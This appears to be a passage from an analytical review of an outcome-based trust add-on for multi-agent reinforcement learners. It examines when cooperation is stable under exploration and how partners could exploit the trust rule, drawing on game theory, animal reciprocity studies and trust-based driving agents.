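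No one has tested whether ETL's cooperation is of this kind, but the method has the main ingredient, an exploration rate that falls while things go well. In the Tower, trust can also set the action directly, if the paper's agents follow the thesis's pseudocode. A trusting agent that isn't very hungry would keep taking 1 unit even if its own estimates favoured 2, because the rule fixes that choice.

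### Genuine cooperation can need low exploration too

Cooperation can be genuine even when the exploration rate is low. Q-learners that remember the last round can learn win-stay lose-shift, which can pass the test when the same two partners keep meeting. Bertrand and colleagues ran their self-play learners, which share one table, 100 times for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. Cooperation was most likely when both rates were small. Every run failed at an exploration rate of 0.2, which they define as the probability of choosing the lower-rated of two actions. This corresponds to a rate of 0.4 under the definition that Geng and colleagues use.

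Bertrand and colleagues attribute the failure to win-stay lose-shift no longer being stable at that rate. Geng and colleagues' formula for repeated partners suggests that, with this experiment's payoffs and discount factor, the strategy is still stable, but only barely. The advantage of cooperating over defecting after a good round is about 15% of what it would be without exploration, which is small enough to be easily lost in the noise of learning.

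This fits the findings of Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*. They studied two separate Q-learners that never stop exploring and so keep moving between strategies. These agents can spend most of their time on cooperative strategies. To predict when they do, Meylahn and Schäfer compared how far the best action is ahead of the alternative under win-stay lose-shift and under constant defection. The smaller the lead, the more often chance reverses the order and the agents leave that strategy. This comparison predicted their simulation results well.

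ETL lets the exploration rate ε rise as high as 0.9, far above any of these rates. At that level, win-stay lose-shift would be stable only if helping gave the partner more than 110 times what the helper gave up. Exploration rises toward this ceiling only while an agent's trust is fluctuating, so the ceiling doesn't rule out cooperation in calm periods. But exploration rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in 24 steps of fluctuating trust and takes 439 steps of steady trust to fall back. A short disturbance could therefore leave agents acting largely at random for a long time, and their random moves could unsettle the trust of others.

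### When the resource makes restraint pay

Cooperation can also pass the test when agents have no information about each other, if the environment responds to their actions. Geng and colleagues model this with a donation game that has a good state A and a degraded state B. Helping always lowers the helper's payoff by c, but it gives the partner b_A in state A and a smaller benefit, b_B, in state B. The next round takes place in state A if both agents cooperate and in state B if either defects. The agents see only which state they are in.

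Cooperating in both states is stable, when exploration is rare, if

δ > c / (b_A − b_B)

An agent that defects once saves c now. In the next round its partner still cooperates, but the agent receives b_B instead of b_A. Both then cooperate in the degraded state, which restores the good one. Defecting therefore loses the agent b_A − b_B one round later, so it keeps cooperating if δ(b_A − b_B) > c, without anyone having to remember who defected or punish them.

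The researchers simulated this game with b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, for which δ must exceed one third. They set δ to 0.999 and had the agents start by defecting. The agents consistently learned to cooperate in both states. A less forgiving pattern, in which agents cooperate in the good state and defect in the degraded one, can also be stable, but random mistakes easily disrupt it.

Exploration weakens this incentive as well. An agent's restraint preserves the good state only if its partner also cooperates now, and the good state is worth having only if the partner cooperates again in the next round. Each of these has a probability of 1 − ε/2, so the condition becomes

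δ × (b_A − b_B) × (1 − ε/2)² > c

In the simulated game, δ must exceed 0.37 when ε is 0.1 and 0.59 when ε is 0.5. When ε is 0.9, the highest value ETL allows, δ would have to exceed 1.1, which is impossible because δ cannot be greater than 1. Agents that explore this much therefore have no reason to show restraint, even in an environment that rewards it.

A renewable resource can meet the condition because what agents take today affects how much is available tomorrow. But renewal alone isn't enough. In the five-agent fishery, an agent that took an extra ton still gained overall because the other four bore most of the loss. In the two-state game, by contrast, a single defection degrades the whole environment, and the defector bears the full drop from b_A to b_B. Agents are most likely to benefit from restraint when the damage is abrupt and falls heavily on whoever causes it.

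Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. Geng and colleagues also analysed a group version, which multiplies members' contributions by r_A in the good state and r_B in the degraded one, then divides the total equally. The risk of degradation equals the fraction of members who defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Cooperation in both states is stable only in groups smaller than r_A + δ(r_A − r_B). With the simulated values of r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2, such a group can have at most four members.

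ETL's grid world has the right kind of feedback, since harvested tiles go into cooldown. Whether restraint is a best response depends on how long the cooldown lasts and how often the agent that harvested a tile would otherwise have returned to it. Chen and colleagues report neither, so the published description isn't enough to apply the test to the grid.

The Tower is a clearer case because the platform is refilled every round, so the food supply never degrades. This makes b_A − b_B zero, and no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation. An agent's greed can make only its neighbours' behaviour worse. If their trust falls and they begin to take more, that loss of trust could discourage greed in the same way a degrading environment would.

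### A greedy neighbour in the Tower

Suppose three agents always take 1 unit and the fourth takes 2 whenever it can. On any of the top three floors, the greedy agent finds at least 2 units and eats 2. On the bottom floor it finds 1, because each of the others has taken 1. It therefore averages (2 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.75 units a round. The other three average 0.75 units each, because each goes without food in one round out of four.

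The same calculation for other numbers of greedy agents gives these averages:

| Greedy agents | Food per greedy agent | Food per sharing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | – |

An agent eats more by taking 2, whatever the others do. It gains 0.75 units a round by switching from sharing to greed if the other three share, and 0.5 if all three are greedy.

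Falling trust would reduce what the greedy agent gets. If one of its neighbours loses trust and starts taking 2 units, the original greedy agent drops from 1.75 to 1.33. The two agents that still share also drop, from 0.75 to 0.67, because the neighbour can't direct its response at the original greedy agent. It doesn't know which agent that is, and any agent could be the next one below it.

If all three neighbours lose trust, everyone averages 1 unit, the same as the greedy agent would have had by sharing all along. The greedy agent can't average less than that, because an agent that always takes 2 units still gets them on the top two floors when everyone else is greedy. Before trust collapsed, it averaged up to 1.75 units. So if only food counted, no loss of trust, however fast or complete, could make greed worse than sharing.

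That leaves the penalty for starvation, which agents risk when everyone is greedy. It could outweigh the gain from greed if agents starve easily and value the future enough, but the learner would also have to connect the penalty to its own earlier greed. The second unit of food brings an immediate reward, whereas the penalty comes only after the neighbours have lost trust, changed their behaviour and left the agent hungry for several rounds. The agent can't observe their trust, so it has little evidence of the connection.

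The other agents' trust might not even fall. With one greedy agent in the tower, they still eat in three rounds out of four. If each meal raises trust by a fixed amount and each empty platform lowers it by another, their trust declines on average only when the drop is more than three times the rise. The greedy agent always finds food, so its trust could stay high.

### Would agents keep the add-on?

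In the grid world and the Tower, Chen and colleagues gave ETL either to every agent or to none. To test whether ETL is in an agent's own interest, they would need to let agents choose whether to keep it. A simple test would run the Tower with every mix of ETL agents and ordinary learners and compare their rewards. If an agent gets more reward when all four have ETL than when it is the only one without it, no agent has a reason to drop ETL. A fuller test would let each agent learn from its own long-run reward whether to switch ETL on or off.

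The table above suggests that in the Tower, an agent that dropped ETL and learned to take 2 units would raise its average from 1 to 1.75 if the other three kept sharing. The grid world is harder to predict because its tiles recover.

Economists have run similar experiments with simpler add-ons, mostly because they worry about pricing algorithms. Sellers that keep prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, and each could gain by undercutting the rest. The closest parallel to ETL is *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023). Its agents cooperate if the estimated value of cooperating, plus a fixed bonus, is higher than the estimated value of defecting. Like ETL, the bonus changes an agent's choices but not its reward. Each player then picks the bonus size that earns it the most.

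In Compte's main example, each player receives 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. Two learners without a bonus averaged 1.16 because they spent most of their time in mutual defection. When one of them adopted a small bonus, its own average rose to 1.45 and its partner's to 1.56. The bonus helped both return to cooperation, so the agent that had it benefited even though its partner gained more. Compte finds that players can settle on positive bonuses out of self-interest. However, a partner can exploit an agent whose bonus is large. Against an agent with the largest bonus tested, a partner without one averaged 1.89, and both cooperated in only 19% of rounds.

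This is the best evidence that a selfish agent might want to keep something like ETL. It applies to two agents that strongly affect each other and get twice as much reward from mutual cooperation as from mutual defection. In the Tower, sharing and universal greed provide the same average amount of food, so agents have much less to gain from escaping greed.

An agent's owner could also keep ETL and change its settings. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) let two players each choose the exploration rate of their own Q-learner. Conjeaud proved that whenever neither player can gain by changing its rate, both earn more than they would from mutual defection. In simulations, though, players tended to choose higher rates than would have been best for them jointly. A learner that explores more than its partner finds out sooner that defection earns more, and it benefits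 until the partner finds out too. The problem got worse with more players, because each one bore less of the damage it did to cooperation.

Studies that give designers more settings to choose from disagree about whether cooperation survives the designers' self-interest. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) lets two sellers choose the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor of their pricing algorithms, and simulates all one million combinations. When each seller chose what was best for itself, prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Strongly collusive prices required settings that the sellers would have had to agree on. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), sellers start from policies trained in advance and choose how fast to keep learning. Some combinations sustain moderate collusion, and neither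 seller would want to change its choice. Whether cooperation survives seems to depend on which choices the designers have.

### When one designer controls every agent

A designer who controls all the agents doesn't have to care whether a single agent would do better without ETL. The designer only needs the group to do well, and can install ETL in every agent with no way for an agent to remove it. Several of the uses that Chen and colleagues propose are of this kind, such as a game studio that runs all the harvesting bots on a map.

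The reply is sound, but it doesn't address the risk to the studio from the bots' own learning. If they cooperate only because they explore too little to discover that taking more would increase their reward, a change that makes them explore more could end the cooperation even if ETL stays in place. A designer with this much control also has simpler options, such as hard-coding a fixed portion for each agent or rewarding each agent for the group's catch, as in the fishery example.

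Chen and colleagues, however, motivate ETL with agents that come from different organisations. Each organisation can remove ETL from its own agents or change its settings, so cooperation lasts only if each organisation benefits from keeping ETL.

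## Can an agent judge others by its own rewards alone?

ETL is an outcome-based rule, meaning that an agent uses only its own results to decide whether to cooperate. Such a rule works among strangers and where agents can't see each other. But an agent that finds an empty platform can't tell whether a neighbour was greedy or something went wrong by accident, because its reward is the same either way. Biologists and computer scientists studied such rules long before ETL, and their findings give a fairly good idea of when ETL should work.

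### Help from anyone, for anyone

ETL's closest counterpart in evolutionary theory is generalised reciprocity, which means helping anyone after being helped, without knowing who helped. The model most like ETL is in *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity in state-based social dilemmas*, by Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues (2018). In this model, an individual becomes more willing to cooperate when its accumulated payoff rises and less willing when it falls, whoever caused the change. The model covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and common-pool resources, and some individuals in it may always defect. The researchers show that everyone who follows the rule ends up cooperating as much as possible without making a net loss.

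The rule protects its followers from a net loss, but they can still earn less than those who take advantage of them. For example, half of a large population might always defect in a donation game with random partners, where the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 4. A follower who always helps loses 1 a round and receives 2 on average, so it gains 1 overall and keeps helping. Followers stop only if more than three quarters of the population defect. The defectors gain 2 a round because they receive the same help and give none.

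Stojkoski and colleagues assume that individuals follow the rule and don't ask whether they would keep it. *Promoting cooperation by preventing exploitation* (2017) cites earlier work in which a rule based on an internal state evolved in small steps under a wide range of conditions. But in the model in Rankin and Taborsky's *Assortment and the Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity* (2009), generalised reciprocity can't evolve in a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, though it can evolve if cooperators meet each other more often than by chance.

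Van Doorn and Taborsky (2011), in *The Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity on Social Interaction Networks*, explain why. One act of help starts a chain in which each recipient helps a random neighbour, until the chain reaches a defector, who keeps the benefit and passes nothing on. Helping pays only if the chain comes back often enough. If k is the average number of times it returns to someone who has already passed it on, natural selection favours helpers when

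c < b × k / (k + 1)

With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, k must be above one third. In a large, well-mixed population with many defectors, a chain usually ends before it returns. It returns more often in a small group, or in a network where each individual has few neighbours.

Van Doorn and Taborsky tested this on real animal networks, including the companionships of 62 bottlenose dolphins. If recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, helpers did better than defectors only once they made up more than 71% of the population. If recipients gained ten times as much, the threshold was 44%. In simulations with the fivefold benefit, chance sometimes pushed helpers past the threshold, and they then stayed dominant more than three times as long as defectors. Helpers averaged 75% of the population in the long run.

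### How group size limits forgiveness

*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) compares generalised reciprocity with direct reciprocity, in which an individual decides whether to cooperate with a partner based on that partner's past behaviour towards them. Random pairs from a finite population play the donation game repeatedly. Under either rule, full cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ > c/b, where δ is roughly the probability that the same two players will meet again and works much like a discount factor.

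Generalised reciprocity leaves much less room for forgiveness, though. A rule needs some forgiveness because otherwise one accidental refusal can pass from partner to partner through the group. But too much forgiveness makes defection profitable. When interactions continue indefinitely (δ = 1), the highest probability of helping after a bad experience that still keeps full cooperation an equilibrium is 1 − c/b under direct reciprocity. Under generalised reciprocity it is

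(b − c) / (b + (n − 2)c)

For a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, this gives:

| Population | Direct reciprocity | Generalised reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 57% |
| 10 | 80% | 31% |
| 50 | 80% | 8% |

The limit falls because an individual that meets a defector retaliates against its next partner, who in a large group is probably someone else. The defector bears only a small part of the retaliation, so retaliation has to be almost certain to deter defection.

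Populations may also fail to reach the cooperative equilibrium. In simulations where 50 individuals imitated successful strategies, generalised reciprocity led to defection even when interactions were long, while direct reciprocity led mostly to cooperation. Adding generalised reciprocity to the available rules also reduced cooperation overall. As long as everyone cooperates, both rules produce the same behaviour, so a population can drift from direct to generalised reciprocity, and defectors can then invade. Pal and colleagues found stable cooperation when individuals tried a random strategy in about 10% of their updates, but direct reciprocity sustained it.

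These results favour ETL in small groups whose members keep meeting. The Tower has four agents that meet repeatedly, but sharing there doesn't increase the total amount of food. Unless food is worth more to a hungry agent than to the one that left it, b equals c in the terms of the donation game, and δ would have to exceed 1.

### Rats, dogs and starlings

Some animals do behave this way. In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, Rutte and Taborsky (2007) trained female rats to pull a stick that delivered an oat flake to the rat in the next compartment but not to themselves. On five successive days, 19 rats met partners that pulled for them, and in a separate round they met partners that didn't. When the researchers then paired each rat with a stranger, the rats pulled 21% more often after receiving help than after receiving none.

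The amount of food can't explain this difference, because in the sessions without help the rats still got their eight flakes once the partner had left. An agent that judged only by its total reward would have treated the two experiences alike, so the rats must have responded to something about the help itself. The experiment supports generalised reciprocity, but it gives weaker support to a rule for judging other agents' conduct by reward alone.

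Rats also use what they know about a particular partner. In a follow-up experiment that Rutte and Taborsky describe, a rat was 50.7% more likely to help a partner that had helped it than to help a stranger after others had helped it. In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* (Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2021), rats met four partners on four consecutive days and then had a chance to repay one of them. They closely matched the amount of help that partner had given. Rutte and Taborsky suggest that animals rely on what they know about a partner if they can, and otherwise on their general experience. ETL is meant for anonymous settings, where agents have only general experience to rely on.

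The preference for known partners isn't universal. In *Working dogs cooperate among one another by generalised reciprocity*, dogs that had received help pulled as often for a different dog as for the one that had helped them. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* reports that even in rats, only females follow the rule in wild-derived strains.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalised reciprocity rules* reports that mothers nursed other mothers' calves more often when other mothers had nursed theirs more often. The study was observational, so it can't show that receiving help caused mothers to give it. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* found that in superb starlings, help from a specific group member predicted help in return, while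 the total help received from the group added little to the prediction.

Leimgruber, Ward and colleagues (2014) reported in *Give What You Get* that capuchin monkeys and four-year-old children passed on both positive and negative outcomes to a third party. One greedy member could start a similar chain of negative outcomes in a group of ETL agents.

### Learners with an aspiration level

Outcome-based rules also developed separately in research on learning. In the Bush–Mosteller model, from mathematical psychology, an agent becomes more likely to repeat an action that brought a high payoff. Later versions compare each payoff with an aspiration level, the payoff that the agent regards as satisfactory. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) notes that reinforcement learners had generally done badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma and studies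 whether an aspiration level that changes with experience can help.

Suppose two agents each have an aspiration level of 2. Mutual defection gives each a payoff of 1, which is below that level and pushes them towards cooperation. Mutual cooperation gives each a payoff of 3, so they keep cooperating. This is a gradual form of win-stay lose-shift, and it breaks down if the aspiration levels fall too quickly. If the level moves 1% of the way towards each new payoff, ten rounds of mutual defection lower it only from 2 to 1.90. If it moves halfway each time, it drops almost to 1, and the agents no longer have a reason to change.

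*Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) reports that such learners established mutual cooperation after 100 rounds, provided they reacted strongly to each payoff and changed their aspirations slowly. The paper also notes that any learner that explores can look random to an opponent, and the rational response to a random player is to defect.

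ETL differs from these learners in how it responds to a good result. An aspiration learner that defects and gets 5 becomes more likely to defect again, because it reinforces whatever it just did. If an ETL agent counts the same 5 as support, its trust rises and it becomes more inclined to cooperate, so trust works more like a mood that affects the next decision. Some models of human behaviour combine the two ideas. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) reviews work that uses aspiration learning to reproduce conditional cooperation and its "moody" variant, in which people's response to others' cooperation also depends on whether they cooperated themselves in the previous round.

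### Consequentialist conditional cooperation

An outcome-based rule from 2017 came with a proof. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, designed it at Facebook AI Research for games between two agents that can't fully observe each other. The agent keeps track of its average reward. It cooperates while that average is above a threshold and defects otherwise:

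threshold = (1 − leniency) × reward when both cooperate + leniency × reward when only the agent cooperates

Both rewards are long-run averages, and the designer chooses a leniency between 0 and 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two rewards are 3 and 0, so a leniency of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two guarantees. If the partner always follows the cooperative policy, both agents earn as much in the long run as two cooperators would. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's long-run average below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would if both defected, which is less than under mutual cooperation. The agent can return to cooperation if the partner raises its average again by giving it extra reward.

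The guarantees don't cover a partner that defects rarely enough to keep the agent above the threshold. With a leniency of 0.1, a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma can defect in slightly less than 10% of rounds and earn almost 3.2 a round, while the agent gets about 2.7 and keeps cooperating. But the designer chooses how big this loophole is.

The proof also assumes that, for any pair of policies, the long-run reward rate doesn't depend on the starting state. This is true of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but not of a lake that stays empty once the fish are gone, where careful fishing yields 10 tons a month if the lake starts full and nothing if it starts empty. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to irreversible depletion, which is the worst outcome in a commons.

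The guarantees hold only in the long run, and an average over the whole past can be slow to change. After 900 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner could defect for 100 rounds in a row before the agent's average fell from 3 to 2.7. ETL has an advantage here because its trust state can't rise above 1, which limits how much trust past successes can build up.

ETL also needs less preparation than Peysakhovich and Lerer's method, which trains two policies before the agent meets a partner. The selfish policy is trained by giving each agent its own reward, and the cooperative one by adding its partner's reward. The agent then only has to choose between them. This gives it a well-defined way to cooperate even in a complicated game, but someone has to control the training and know both agents' rewards. Chen and colleagues set out to avoid that requirement.

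### Fishing and playing Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the method in a game called Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. An agent gains 1 for catching a young fish and 3 for a mature one, so catching a young fish may deprive its partner of 3. Agents trained selfishly caught everything. Agents that judged their partners by outcomes cooperated with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. The game tests restraint, but overfishing can't cause a permanent collapse because new fish appear at random whatever the agents do.

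The second test used the video game Pong with altered rewards. A player that scores gets 1 point and its opponent loses 2, so both do best by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring. The researchers compared their method with an earlier one of their own, which judges a partner's actions and needs far more computation. The earlier method estimates how much the partner gains from each uncooperative move, then defects for long enough to cancel that gain.

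They also tried a riskier version of Pong in which, when a player scores, the opponent has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 20 points, so the expected loss is still 2. The table shows three measures. The first is an agent's reward when it plays a copy of itself. The second, safety, is its reward against a defector minus what a defector would get in its place. The third, incentive, is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the agent than by defecting.

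| | Against itself | Safety | Incentive | Against itself (risky) | Safety (risky) | Incentive (risky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| **Judge by outcomes** | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| **Judge by actions** | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, judging by outcomes worked at least as well as the more demanding method of judging by actions. In the risky version, defectors exploited agents that judged by outcomes, and a partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating. The games lasted only 1,000 time steps, which was too short for these agents to detect defection early enough from their rewards. After an opponent has scored ten goals, there is still a 35% chance that the agent has lost nothing. An agent that judges by actions can react to the first goal.

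In both versions, two agents that judged by actions did worse together than two that judged by outcomes. Judging by actions requires accurate estimates of what each action will lead to, and errors can make a cooperative partner seem uncooperative.

### How much a partner can take from a trusting agent

ETL has a loophole like the one in consequentialist conditional cooperation, but its size is harder to see. After each step, an agent with ETL updates its trust state as follows:

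new T = T + αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T)

The result always stays between −1 and 1. The weights α and β determine how strongly support s and dissatisfaction d affect trust. T̄ is a smoothed average of past trust, and the last term pulls trust towards it. That term slows a lasting rise or fall without reversing it, so we can leave it out when calculating which way trust drifts.

Chen and colleagues give no values for these weights or for the two signals in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the values here are only illustrative. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.2, and the agent cooperates as long as its trust is high. When its partner cooperates, the agent receives 3, or 60% of the maximum, so let s be 0.6 and d be 0. When its partner defects, the agent receives nothing, so let s be 0 and d be 1. Trust then rises by 0.06 each time the partner cooperates and drops by 0.2 each time the partner defects.

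Ten cooperative moves restore exactly the trust lost through three defections, so the partner can defect in 3 rounds out of 13, or about 23%, without trust falling over time. If trust starts at 1 and the partner spaces its defections evenly, trust never drops below 0.76. The partner earns 3.46 a round instead of 3, and the trusting agent gets 2.31. Against tit-for-tat, the same tactic would earn the partner less than steady cooperation. If it defects once and then cooperates, it earns 5 in the first round and 0 in the second, while cooperating in both would earn 6.

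The agent's payoff of 2.31 is still more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. As in the model by Stojkoski and colleagues, the rule saves the agent from the worst outcome but leaves its partner with the larger share. The agent would fail by Chen and colleagues' measure because it averages less than 2.5.

The paper's tournament didn't test for this. Delayed-defect switches to defecting all the time, which makes trust collapse, and the random player defects in half of its rounds, far above 23%. A partner that stays just below that limit would better test the claim that ETL avoids long-term exploitation. ETL's trust in such a partner would keep moving up and down, which might make ETL explore more, depending on how much fluctuation the designer allows.

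Rare, large losses make the loophole much bigger. Suppose a partner defects in every round, but the defection does visible harm only one time in ten, as in risky Pong. If the other nine rounds look supportive, trust rises by an average of 0.9 × 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.034 a round. The designer could fix this by making dissatisfaction, d, proportional to the loss, since ETL puts no upper limit on d. With d = 10 for a large loss, trust would fall on average. But a single large loss would then lower trust by 2, from its maximum to its minimum, even if it was an accident.

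### The price of a harsher rule

The obvious remedy for exploitation is to give bad outcomes more weight. The table shows how β changes the result in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with everything else as before:

| β | Defections before trust falls | Partner earns | Trusting agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.5% | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 0.2 | 23.1% | 3.46 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 10.7% | 3.21 | 2.68 |
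| 1.0 | 5.7% | 3.11 | 2.83 |

A higher β limits how much an exploiter can take, but it also makes the agent less tolerant of accidental defections, because exploitation and accidents have the same effect on its payoff. A well-meaning partner with an exploration rate of 0.2 defects by accident in 10% of rounds. The agent's trust in this partner barely holds at β = 0.5 and falls at β = 1.

At β = 0.2, a partner's random moves alone lower trust once its exploration rate exceeds 46%, which is well below the maximum ETL allows. A harsher rule lowers this threshold, so exploration spreads from one agent to the next after fewer mistakes.

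### A drought that nobody caused

A shortage, unlike a mistake, can come from the weather rather than from another agent, and an agent that judges by outcomes may blame its neighbours for it. People do something similar. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person chose between two dice, one likely to split some money fairly and the other likely to split it unfairly. Participants who judged that person relied heavily on how the die landed, rather than on which die the person had picked.

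Suppose that the five agents in the fishery example have been taking a sustainable 10 tons each, but in one dry month the fish grow back to only 80 tons instead of 100. Growth then returns to normal. What happens next depends on how the agents respond:

| Catch per agent | Stock after the drought | One month later | Two months later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tons | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
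| 10 tons | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 tons, then 10 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The agents have to take less than usual for one month, because even their usual catch would empty the lake. If the drought lowers their trust and they take more to protect themselves, they will empty it sooner, and their falling catches will seem to confirm that the others are greedy.

Whether ETL agents would do this depends on how they act when trust is low, which Chen and colleagues describe in different ways. They write that low trust leads to "defensive or self-protective actions", and in the thesis's rule for the Tower this means taking 2 units instead of 1. But for the harvesting games they have in mind, they expect falling trust to make agents more conservative and let an overused spot recover.

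The cautious response would save the lake after a drought, but it would reward a greedy neighbour. If one agent took 15 tons every month, the other four could keep the lake full by cutting their own catch to 8.75 tons each, and the greedy agent would have no reason to stop. The defensive response might discourage a greedy neighbour but could turn a drought into a collapse. The designer has to choose between them in advance, because a drought and a greedy neighbour can look the same to an agent that sees only a shrinking stock and a smaller catch.

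None of the three ETL experiments includes a shortage of this kind. This gap matters because cooperation may be especially useful when conditions fluctuate. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) finds that unconditional cooperation can be stable in a fluctuating environment under certain conditions, even without reciprocity. Agents that stop cooperating after bad luck could lose the benefits of cooperation when they most need them.

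### Comparing results with what was to be expected

An agent could avoid some false blame by comparing its reward with what it should expect under the circumstances. Peysakhovich and Lerer do this by simulating many games between two cooperators and between a cooperator and a defector, then setting a threshold for each point in the game. They base the cooperative side of the threshold on an unlucky game rather than an average one. In the Fishery example, they use the 10th percentile of cooperative games. This allows for ordinary bad luck, but a drought more severe than any in the simulations would still look like defection.

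Working out what catch to expect in this way requires a good model of the environment and of how cooperative agents behave in it, but ETL's appeal is that a designer can add it to an agent without such a model. The agent could instead learn what to expect from its own past catches, but then an exploiter could gradually lower its expectations. Suppose that the expected catch moves 10% of the way towards the actual catch each month, and that greedy neighbours reduce the actual catch by a further 0.05 tons each month. After 100 months, the agent's catch has fallen from 10 tons to 5, but it has never been more than half a ton below what the agent expected.

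Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the agents' rewards with each other to account for shocks that affect everyone equally. If a drought halves every catch, the ratio between two agents' catches stays the same, so neither has grounds to blame the other. If one agent takes more than its share, the ratio changes. But this test can't detect a group whose members all overfish equally, because the ratio stays the same then too. In the Tower, it would often flag innocent agents, since a random floor can leave one agent with food and another without. It also requires each agent to know what the others earn, and ETL was designed to work without that information.

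## What is gained by knowing the partner?

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with ETL loses nothing by looking only at its own rewards. It has one opponent per game and can infer that opponent's move from its own payoff, because the payoff is different for each of the four outcomes. ETL therefore has the same information as tit-for-tat in this game, so the tournament couldn't show what an agent loses by ignoring identities and moves.

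In a larger group, the reward combines the effects of several agents' actions. An agent that knows who did what can respond only to the one responsible. To do this, it has to recognise the others when it meets them again and observe some of their conduct. Chen and colleagues object that earlier trust-based learners relied on persistent identities and repeated meetings, which anonymous game lobbies don't offer. Their own equation would allow a separate trust state for each recognisable partner, but they report no experiment in which an agent trusts some partners more than others.

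### Trust scores for individual partners

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, gave automated cars a trust score for each nearby vehicle. In their simulation, cars joining a highway from a ramp have to merge with traffic that includes human-driven vehicles. Each score lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. A car updates it according to whether the neighbour's action helped the car reach its own goal:

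new trust = 0.4 × old trust + 0.6 × (1 if the action helped, 0 if not)

If the score is at least 0.4, the car cooperates, for example by yielding or opening a gap. If it is lower, the car drives defensively and may keep its lane.

With these settings, the switch between yielding and caution works like tit-for-tat. A helpful action always brings trust to at least 0.6. An unhelpful one cuts trust to 0.4 times its old value, which is below the threshold because the old value never quite reaches 1. The car therefore starts cooperative and then responds only to the neighbour's last action.

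The longer history affects the car's reward, which mixes its own results with those of its neighbours. The neighbours' share is (trust − 0.4) / 0.6, or zero if trust is below 0.4. Starting from no trust, one helpful action raises this share to 33% and three in a row raise it to 89%. ETL never changes the reward this way. A car that trusts its neighbours is rewarded for their safety, comfort and speed, so it may cooperate because its goals have changed. It also needs data on how its neighbours are doing, which cars within 100 metres of each other exchange ten times a second.

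In the heaviest traffic, with every vehicle automated, the collision rate was 2.5% with the full method. It was 5.2% with fixed merging rules, 4% with learners that didn't explicitly cooperate, and about 3.2% with a method that used trust but no learning. These figures support the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the contribution of trust.

An ablation should have shown what trust contributes, but its results are contradictory. Pan and colleagues write that the full method performed best, but their table lists percentage reductions compared with fixed rules, and the full method has the smallest reduction on every measure. For example, it cut travel time by 3.8%, while the version without trust cut it by 4.9%. Either the table has the wrong headings or adding trust made the cars perform slightly worse. They also leave deceptive vehicles to future work. Since one helpful action is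 enough to restore cooperation, a vehicle could behave well just before it needs a gap.

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, use a slower rule that gives bad conduct more weight. Their software contains twenty test environments in which agents both cooperate and compete. In those that model trust, an agent observes how much its partner contributes and compares this with the partner's baseline. The result is a signal *s* between −1 and 1, which changes trust as follows:

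- If *s* is positive, trust rises by 0.10 × *s* × (1 − trust).
- If *s* is negative, trust falls by 0.30 × |*s*| × trust.

Twenty-five steps of full cooperation raise trust from 0.20 to 0.94, and five consecutive steps of full defection then bring it back below 0.20. Pant and Yu attribute this loss to a single defection, but under their equation one step of full defection lowers trust only from 0.94 to 0.66. That is still a heavy penalty, because the partner needs 17 cooperative steps to repair the damage.

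Pant and Yu's rule is also harder to exploit than ETL's. In the earlier example, a partner could defect in 23% of rounds and keep an ETL agent's trust close to its maximum, because each event moved trust by a fixed amount. Under Pant and Yu's rule, the size of each step depends on how much trust is left to gain or lose. If a partner fully defects in a fraction *f* of steps and fully cooperates in the rest, trust averages (1 − *f*) / (1 + 2*f*) in the long run. That is 0.75 for a partner that defects 10% of the time and 0.53 for one that defects 23% of the time. Trust therefore reflects the partner's record instead of staying high until defections pass some limit. This advantage comes from the form of the equation rather than from knowing the partner, so ETL could adopt it without tracking identities.

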